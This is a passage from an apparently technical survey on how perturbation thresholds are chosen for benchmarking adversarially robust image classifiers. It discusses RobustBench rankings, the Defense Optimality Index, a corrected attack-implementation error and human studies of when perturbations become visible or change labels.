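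Scionis and colleagues show only one pair of ℓ∞ networks whose order reverses above the customary threshold. On ImageNet, the Rodriguez-Munoz network leads the Chen network 54.1% to 45.3% at 4/255 but falls behind it at larger thresholds.

Their other results point to at least one more such pair. On CIFAR-10, the Cui network leads a Gowal network by 67.9% to 66.7% at 8/255. It probably also leads on clean images, since RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for defences, lists clean accuracies of 92.2% and 88.7% for what appear to be the same two networks. Yet the Gowal network has the larger average distance, so it must lead at some thresholds, most likely beyond 8/255.

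Small differences in accuracy may also be sampling error. With 1,000 images, an accuracy near 67% has a margin of about ±3 points. The margin for the difference between two networks is smaller when both are tested on the same images, but it is still about ±2 points if their results differ on a tenth of them. At 8/255, the Cui network leads the Wang network by one image in 1,000. One image also separates first and second place on ImageNet at 4/255, and third place is ten images behind first. Some of the two-place moves on ImageNet could be chance. Different training norms can't explain them, because all ten networks were trained for ℓ∞.

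### Does the Defense Optimality Index avoid choosing a threshold?

The area-based ranking by Scionis and colleagues uses a score called the Defense Optimality Index. For every image, they take the largest distance that any defence in the pool achieves. These distances define an imaginary best defence, and the index divides the area under a real defence's curve by the area under the imaginary one's. Since the areas cover the full range of distances, the index is a ratio of averages:

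index = average distance of the defence / average of the best distance for each image

Suppose the pool contains defences A and B, and the test set has three images. In units of 1/255, A has distances 2, 6 and 10, and B has 4, 5 and 6. The best distances for the three images are 4, 6 and 10, which average 6.67. A averages 6, so it scores 6/6.67, or 90%. B averages 5, so it scores 75%.

Now add a defence C with distances 1, 1 and 40:

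| Defence | Distances | Index before C | Index after C | Average with distances capped at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 6, 10 | 90% | 36% | 5.3 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 75% | 30% | 5.0 |
| C | 1, 1, 40 | – | 84% | 3.3 |

The scores of A and B fall by more than half, although neither defence has changed. Their order stays the same because both scores have the same denominator. The choice of pool therefore affects how we interpret a score of 84%, but not which of two defences ranks higher. Scionis and colleagues publish a fixed pool to keep the scores from changing.

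C's first place is a more serious problem. Two of its three images fail at 1/255, and it is the sole leader only at thresholds from 10/255 to 40/255. The index gives that range 30 times the weight of a range 1/255 wide near zero. If we cap distances at 8, C comes last.

The index replaces the choice of a threshold with a choice of weights, and different weights can change how networks rank. On CIFAR-10, the Gowal network ranks first on the ℓ∞ index but third at 8/255. On ImageNet, the Rodriguez-Munoz network ranks fourth on the index but first at 4/255.

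The user still has to choose a norm, and that choice can change a network's rank. The Gowal network ranks 13th in ℓ0, 14th in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ2. Attack strength matters less. There is one ranking for each combination of norm and data set, and six of the eight keep the same order whether the attacks use 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries.

The index captures differences that accuracy at a single threshold can miss. Two CIFAR-10 networks have nearly equal accuracies of 51.2% and 51.5% at 8/255, but their index scores are 69.3% and 62.5%. The first network's average distance is about 11% larger.

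### The case for a fixed threshold

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) chose the customary thresholds for their leaderboard and also used the CIFAR-10 values for CIFAR-100. They run the same attack on every defence, independently of its developers, and lower the published accuracy if someone finds a better attack. With an agreed threshold, developers can't compare results across thresholds and then report the one where their method does best.

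A fixed threshold also lets a benchmark test defences on the task they were trained for. A network trained for 2/255 may do badly at 8/255 because its developers gave up robustness at that threshold to gain accuracy elsewhere. Croce and colleagues match the leaderboard's thresholds to those used in training. They endorse earlier criticism of another benchmark, DEEPSEC, for testing defences outside their training conditions and with overly large perturbations.

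In some applications, the threshold is a requirement. If an operator needs a classifier to withstand every change up to 4/255, accuracy at 4/255 measures that. A second classifier with lower accuracy at 4/255 would be the wrong choice, even if it had a larger average distance and did well at 12/255.

The number of extra queries needed to produce a whole curve instead of one point depends on the defence. AutoAttack drops each image once one of its attacks succeeds, so it uses fewer queries on weaker networks. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, it averaged 195 queries per image on a CIFAR-10 network with no robustness at 8/255 and 6,687 on the Cui network. The attacks that produce a whole curve use 12,000 queries, which is about 60 times as many as AutoAttack used on the weak network but less than twice as many as it used on the Cui network. The extra computation is therefore not a good reason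 to report only one point for a leading defence.

These arguments support having an agreed threshold, but not 8/255 in particular. Croce and colleagues say they took thresholds from the literature, where researchers had chosen them so that the true label stays the same. Any smaller threshold would also meet that condition. Croce and colleagues also warn that a good leaderboard result doesn't guarantee safety in real use.

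### The leaderboard in 2026

In April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 defences for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, up from 63 in the original paper. The best had an accuracy of 73.71%, and the newest entries dated from 2024. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compiled averages for all four groups of defences against small perturbations:

| Data set and threshold | Defences | Average clean accuracy | Average attack accuracy |
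|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

The 23-point difference between the two CIFAR-10 rows doesn't mean the ℓ2 defences are more robust. In the tests by Scionis and colleagues, the four networks trained for ℓ2 alone kept only 30% to 44% accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255. Bunzel describes ℓ2 0.5 as the weaker threat, which fits the smaller loss of clean accuracy in the ℓ2 defences. Their clean accuracy is on average 3.5 points lower than that of ordinary networks of the same or similar design, compared with 7.6 points lower for the ℓ∞ defences.

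Even at a fixed threshold, a stronger attack can change how defences rank. MeanSparse, a defence that modifies an already trained network, had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would put it first. A stronger attack that approximates the gradient of the modified parts lowered this to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks it second. Bunzel uses the AutoAttack figure and calls MeanSparse the most robust. Another defence fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers reused adversarial examples made for a related network. It would be fifth by AutoAttack accuracy, but RobustBench ranks it 16th.

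Small differences in threshold can change the ranking of defences with similar accuracy. According to RobustBench, seven of its entries use 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. The listed defences lose an average of about 4.3 percentage points of accuracy per 1/255 between clean images and 8/255. At that rate, testing the seven at 8/255 would lower their accuracy by about 0.4 points. One of them ranks 63rd with 53.57%, and a loss of 0.4 points would put it behind the next two entries.

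Only one of the 98 leaderboard entries has a certified accuracy as well as an accuracy under attack. It is a small network trained with CROWN-IBP, with 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and 32.24% certified accuracy, so its robust accuracy at 8/255 is known to within 0.4 points. It ranks 92nd, and the six defences below it are certainly less robust on this test set, because attacks have reduced each of them to less than 32.24%. The leaderboard gives no lower bound for the 91 entries above it, so their true robust accuracies could be lower than their accuracies under attack.

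### An attack that exceeded its limit

The threshold stated in a paper is accurate only if the code enforces it. In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence, "ensemble everything everywhere", that gives a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of the network's layers. Under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255, it kept about 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100.

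In November 2024, a team including Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr reported an attack that reduced the accuracy of multi-resolution self-ensembles, a defence against adversarial attacks, to nearly zero. Fort tried to reproduce the result and found perturbations far above the stated limit. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) shows one image with a change of 83/255, more than ten times that limit.

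The attack ran for up to 20 rounds. The code correctly kept every value within 8/255 of each round's starting image, but each round started from the previous round's altered image, not from the original. A pixel value of 60 could therefore rise to 68 in the first round, 76 in the second and 84 in the third. Fort measured maximum changes of about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds, the change could reach 160/255.

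A noise threshold of 160/255 is 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, well above the 0.5 at which an attacker can turn every image into the same grey. An ordinary classifier can then get at most 1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 equally common classes, so a reader could learn almost nothing about the defence from a result near zero.

The team acknowledged the error in December 2024 and corrected the attack. The revised paper, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, gives these accuracies for 100 images from each data set, all at 8/255:

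| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, using a simplified copy of the defence | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The defence's measured robustness rose after the correction but remained far below the AutoAttack estimate. In preliminary results, Fort found an accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that combines all 54 layers of the network. The two results don't conflict, since they concern different models and both are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

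### Checking the threshold an attack used

An attack's success counts at a given threshold if the final altered image is within that distance of the original, even if the attack went farther during its search. One of the corrected attacks by Zhang and colleagues allows changes of 3ε for the first 30% of its steps, 2ε for the next 30%, and ε for the rest. Its final images stay within the limit, so its successes count at 8/255.

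AutoAttack prints the largest change it made, along with the lowest and highest pixel values. In an example that Croce and colleagues publish with their software, the largest change is 0.03137, or 8/255, and the pixel values run from 0 to 1. For the image that Fort found, the same check would have shown a change of about 0.325.

Comparing ε with the pixel range can reveal mistakes of scale. If images have values from 0 to 255 and the tester enters ε as 0.031, the attack can hardly change anything, and the defence looks almost perfectly robust. If images have values from 0 to 1 and the tester enters 8, ε places no effective limit on the attack.

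Normalization can cause a less obvious mistake. Many networks subtract an average from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.5, a change of 8/255 after this step is a change of 4/255 in the original image. For the adversarially trained network that Risse and colleagues tested, a tester who overlooked this would report 68% error at 8/255 when the attack can achieve 92%. If the three colours have different standard deviations, the same mistake gives each colour a different limit. Testers can avoid the problem by making normalization the first step of the model, so that the attack works on values from 0 to 1. Croce and colleagues mention custom normalization among the obstacles to running published defences in a common framework.

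If the attack doesn't clip pixel values, a pixel at 0.99 could rise to 1.02, a value no image file contains. The change would still be within 8/255, so only the check on the lowest and highest values would find the error. Clipping can't make the change exceed the threshold, because the original value is in the valid range and clipping an out-of-range value moves it closer to the original.

Each round of the faulty attack stayed within the limit relative to its own starting image, so a check inside the attack could have missed the changes that accumulated across rounds. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the final images of their main attack and wrote a separate program to test them against the original data and the original defence.

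## Evidence on how large a threshold can sensibly be

A robustness test at ε is fair only if the correct label stays the same throughout the permitted region. If an attacker can turn a handwritten 3 into a real 5 with a change no larger than ε, a classifier that still answers "3" passes the test but gives the wrong answer.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made this assumption explicit. For an image x with correct label y, they define

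ε*(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that people give x + δ a label other than y

leaving out images that people can't label at all. The minimal distance r(x) marks where the model's answer changes, and ε*(x) marks where the right answer changes. A model that is robust on x at a threshold of ε*(x) or more must misclassify at least one image within that threshold, but the benchmark still counts it as correct.

### Distances between classes

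Researchers can measure a related quantity without asking anyone to label new images. They take two images with different labels and compute the distance between them. Risse and colleagues did this for samples of several data sets, and Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, did it for full training sets. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distance between any two images from different classes, on a scale from 0 to 1:

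| Data set | Sample (Risse and colleagues) | Full training set (Yang and colleagues) | Half the smaller figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | – | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.212 | 0.106 (27/255) |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | – | 0.035 (9/255) |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | – | 0.094 | 0.047 (12/255) |
| Restricted ImageNet | – | 0.180 | 0.090 (23/255) |

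Adding images can only lower a minimum, which probably explains why the full training sets give smaller distances.

Half the distance matters because a robust classifier has to give the same label to every image within ε of the original. Suppose two images of traffic signs with different labels are 0.07 apart. The image halfway between them is 0.035 from each. At ε = 0.04, this image is within ε of both signs, so the classifier would have to give it two different labels to be robust on both. It can still classify both signs correctly, but it can be robust on only one of them.

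Risse and colleagues say that accuracy and robustness must conflict once ε reaches the full distance between two images with different labels. At ε = 0.07, a classifier that is robust on the first sign must give the second sign the same label, so it misclassifies the second sign even when the image is unaltered. Perfect robust accuracy is already impossible at half that distance.

Yang and colleagues proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when the perturbation is smaller than half the distance between classes. Their classifier measures how far an input is from each class and picks the nearest. If the classes are at least 2r apart, an unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A perturbation of size ε changes each distance by at most ε, so the image stays closest to its own class when ε is less than r. With 2r = 0.212 and ε = 0.031,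 the perturbed image is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from the others.

The proof assumes that every image in each class is available to the classifier. A real classifier is trained on only a sample, and a new picture of a dog may be closer to a cat in the training set than to any of the dogs. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) calls this misalignment. The customary thresholds for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are all below half the class distance, so they don't rule out a perfectly robust classifier, but the proof doesn't provide a way to train one.

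These distances also don't show where human judgement changes. The nearest 5 to a given 3 in a data set is an ordinary handwritten digit, and a much smaller change may be enough to make that 3 look like a 5. The distance to the nearest image of another class is therefore only an upper bound on ε*(x), and half that distance is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

### Changing what people see in a digit

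Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST by trying to change which digit a person would see. For each of 100 digits, a program searched the training set for the image of another class that came closest after small rotations and shifts. It then changed the digit towards that image, using the full ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

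Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original:

| ℓ∞ threshold | Altered by program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

In ℓ0, the program changed the label of 55% of the digits, with a median of 25 altered pixels out of 784.

The percentages are lower bounds on the share of digits whose label can change, and at 0.4 the program missed many such digits that a person could find. Even at 0.3, a common threshold that is less than half the class distance, the labels of at least a fifth of the digits can change.

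These altered digits expose a weakness in a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ℓ∞ 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program altered at this threshold, the network gave the original label for 96% but matched the human readers' label for only 63% (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the hand-altered digits, it matched their label for 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network's label stays the same even for alterations that would change the label people give.

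Robust training made this kind of error more common. When a perturbation within the 0.3 threshold changed the label people gave a digit, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never did. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at thresholds from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people fell as the training threshold rose. Even networks trained at thresholds below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the undefended one, so a small training threshold reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

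### People's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined the most common threshold. They trained the network that ranked first on RobustBench in 2026, with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can process images, labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. The three people also labelled the unaltered versions, and each did at least 21% worse on the attacked images.

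Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. Some showed no clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, but the benchmark still counted the network's answer as an error.

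The paper estimates average human accuracy at 90.46% for the full set of attacked images. This assumes that people would have been right on all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, none of which the team labelled. On the images the team did label, the estimate implies an accuracy of about 64%. If the attack also changed the class of some of the unlabelled images, human accuracy measured against the original labels would be lower than estimated, and the network's answers on those images would be wrong. Only three team members labelled images, which is a very small sample.

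Without the 727 invalid images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The network's accuracy had to rise because the network had failed on every image removed. The corrected test set can't serve as a benchmark for other networks, since AutoAttack would produce different images for each one.

Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier findings that people are more easily fooled by perturbations made to attack a robust network. An attack on an ordinary network can succeed with changes that mean nothing to a person. As networks become more robust, attacks have to rely more on changes that people also respond to. A threshold that produced few invalid images in 2017 may therefore produce more today, even though each image's ε*(x) has not changed.

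Fort reported a similar effect in 2025 with attacks on his own defence at 8/255. He showed a lecture audience two altered images and a short list of classes. Most of the audience identified a house as a road and a sea as a mountain, as the model had. Fort chose the two images himself, so they can show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

Larger thresholds for CIFAR-10 are harder to justify. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers, and note that some defences still aim for robustness at 32/255. Half the class distance, 27/255, is also too large by this evidence.

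### Human judgement outside the permitted region

A robust model may still disagree with people about images farther from the test set. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four ImageNet classifiers trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. They used an image generator to make 1,008 images, each designed so that two of the classifiers would confidently choose different classes. Sixty people then chose between the same two classes, with ten people judging each image.

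Each classifier agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed for it, while the majority answer of the other participants matched a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The design forces the four classifiers to average 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers matches whatever a person chooses. But a single classifier that labeled the pictures as people do could have scored far higher. Such a classifier reached at least 85.5% in a simulation by Reznik and colleagues.

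Seventeen robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among the 17, classifiers with higher accuracy under attack did not agree more closely with people. Robustness at 4/255 constrains a model only near natural images, and these pictures did not have to be near natural images.

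*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large perturbations that leave the model's label unchanged, the opposite of the usual attack. It describes the gap between people and models on these images conceptually, but does not measure the perturbation size at which people stop recognizing them.

### When does noise become visible?

Many papers justify a threshold by calling the noise imperceptible, which is a different requirement from leaving the correct label unchanged. The evidence that the noise is imperceptible varies widely.

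In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been altered. Each person saw ten photographs in five versions, one unaltered and the others altered at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) used pairs of original and altered face photographs. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested M-Attack-V2, an attack on models that process both images and text, by mixing 25 altered pictures with 25 unaltered ones.

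Mahmood and colleagues relied on their own judgement for ballot bubbles, as did Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021) for CIFAR-10 in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*.

| Images | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds: altered images spotted | More than half | Over 80% | – |
| Faces: correct answers | Chance level | 60.8% | – |
| M-Attack-V2: altered images spotted | – | 27.4% | 42% |
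| Ballot bubbles: researchers' judgement | Imperceptible | Imperceptible | Noticeable |
| CIFAR-10: researchers' judgement | – | – | Barely detectable |

At 8/255, most people noticed the noise in images of birds, but participants thought only about a quarter of the M-Attack-V2 images looked altered. We can't compare the rows exactly because the tasks differ. For instance, Redgrave and Czajka first showed their participants examples of altered images.

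The visibility of noise depends on its pattern as well as its size. In a second test in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, ten people saw 40 images altered by four attacks, all at 16/255, and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from each of two others. Since they had to pick half the images, these figures rank the attacks but don't measure how visible each one is. People also see noise more easily on flat areas of a picture than on textured ones, according to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025).

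Bouniot and colleagues chose two upper limits for a score based on the area under the accuracy curve: 16/255, beyond which they considered the noise visible, and 30/255, beyond which they considered the class unrecognizable. They support both limits with example images rather than a human study. The choice of limit can change which of two versions of their defence scores higher. The invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found at 8/255 suggest that 30/255 is far too high a limit for attacks on today's most robust networks.

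### Visibility, legibility and harm

Visibility can't serve as a test of whether an image's label has changed. An image can be visibly noisy and still easy to recognize, and Bouniot and colleagues argue that a model should classify such images correctly, which supports testing above the threshold of visibility. Conversely, someone who sees only the altered version of Fort's house may see a road and notice nothing wrong.

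Redgrave and Czajka argue that small perturbations are more dangerous than large ones because a human operator can spot the large ones. This is true only if an operator looks at the images, since a fully automatic system can act on an obviously altered image without anyone noticing.

The damage also depends on what the classifier's answer is used for. Mahmood and colleagues considered hackers who compromise a printing company so that it prints ballots with bubbles that look empty but register as votes. Printing and scanning weakened the attacks, but an attack that works on only 5% of bubbles can still change the winner of a close race if many voters leave it blank. A robust accuracy of 95%, which would be excellent on CIFAR-10, could therefore be unacceptable for counting votes.

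### Four ways to choose a threshold

Risse and colleagues argue that a threshold must suit the data, since 0.3 may be reasonable for MNIST but is impossible for German traffic signs. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Vock and colleagues, 2022) sets the threshold by a rule, at half the smallest distance between classes. The rule is used for random noise, and any accuracy lost to noise below that level is avoidable in principle.

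The rule makes the threshold depend on a single pair of images. Yang and colleagues found one SVHN image that appears twice with different labels, which would set the threshold to zero for the whole data set. They reached 0.094 only after removing three of 73,257 training images. The rule can also give a threshold too large for attacks, such as 27/255 for CIFAR-10.

A tester could use a separate threshold for each image, set just below ε*(x), the size of the smallest change that alters the image's true label. Finding ε*(x) would require people to judge many altered versions of every test image, and the MNIST study shows that a search can easily miss the smallest such change.

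Even a perfect value of ε*(x) could not separate harmless changes from meaningful ones of the same size. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, using a change of ℓ2 length 19. Random noise of the same length was imperceptible. A threshold large enough to include that noise in the test would also require the model to call the pineapple a goldfinch.

Redgrave and Czajka vary the limit within each image instead. During training, their method allows no changes to the regions that matter most for recognizing the object. Real attackers don't have to follow this restriction, so the researchers tested the networks against attacks on every pixel. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a small network trained this way kept 35.1% accuracy, compared with 28.4% after ordinary adversarial training. A larger network did worse with their method, keeping 36.5% compared with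 45.5%.

Some measures are designed to match human vision better than a norm does. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. LPIPS compares the internal activations they produce in a neural network, weighted to match human judgements of similarity. Watermarking researchers also use maps that estimate the smallest noticeable change at each pixel, but these maps address whether a change is visible, not whether it alters the image's correct label.

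LPIPS relies on a neural network, so attacks can distort its measurements. The German organisation appliedAI tested this by taking perturbations made for some images and adding them to others, where they looked similar but didn't fool the classifier. When LPIPS used the same type of network as the classifier under attack, it generally gave larger distances for the real adversarial images than for these other images. With two other networks, this difference nearly disappeared for projected gradient descent, but not for attacks that move brightness between pixels. appliedAI concluded that human surveys are still necessary, and the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) also notes that computed measures don't always match human perception.

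Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a perfect distance measure is as hard as solving the classification task itself. A perfect measure would always place images with the same human label closer together than images with different labels. With one labelled example of each class, we could then classify any image correctly by finding the nearest example.

A threshold can be based on what an attacker can physically do. For ballots, the printer and scanner limit which changes reach the classifier, so a tester can measure robustness on printed and scanned bubbles. This ties the threshold to a real attack instead of a convention, but the result holds only for the equipment tested. Election machines stay in use for many years, and attackers can buy better printers in that time. A change that an attacker can print may also change the bubble's correct label, since anyone who can print a faint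 pattern in a bubble can also print a filled one. The tester still has to decide which printed marks a voter or an election official would accept as blank.
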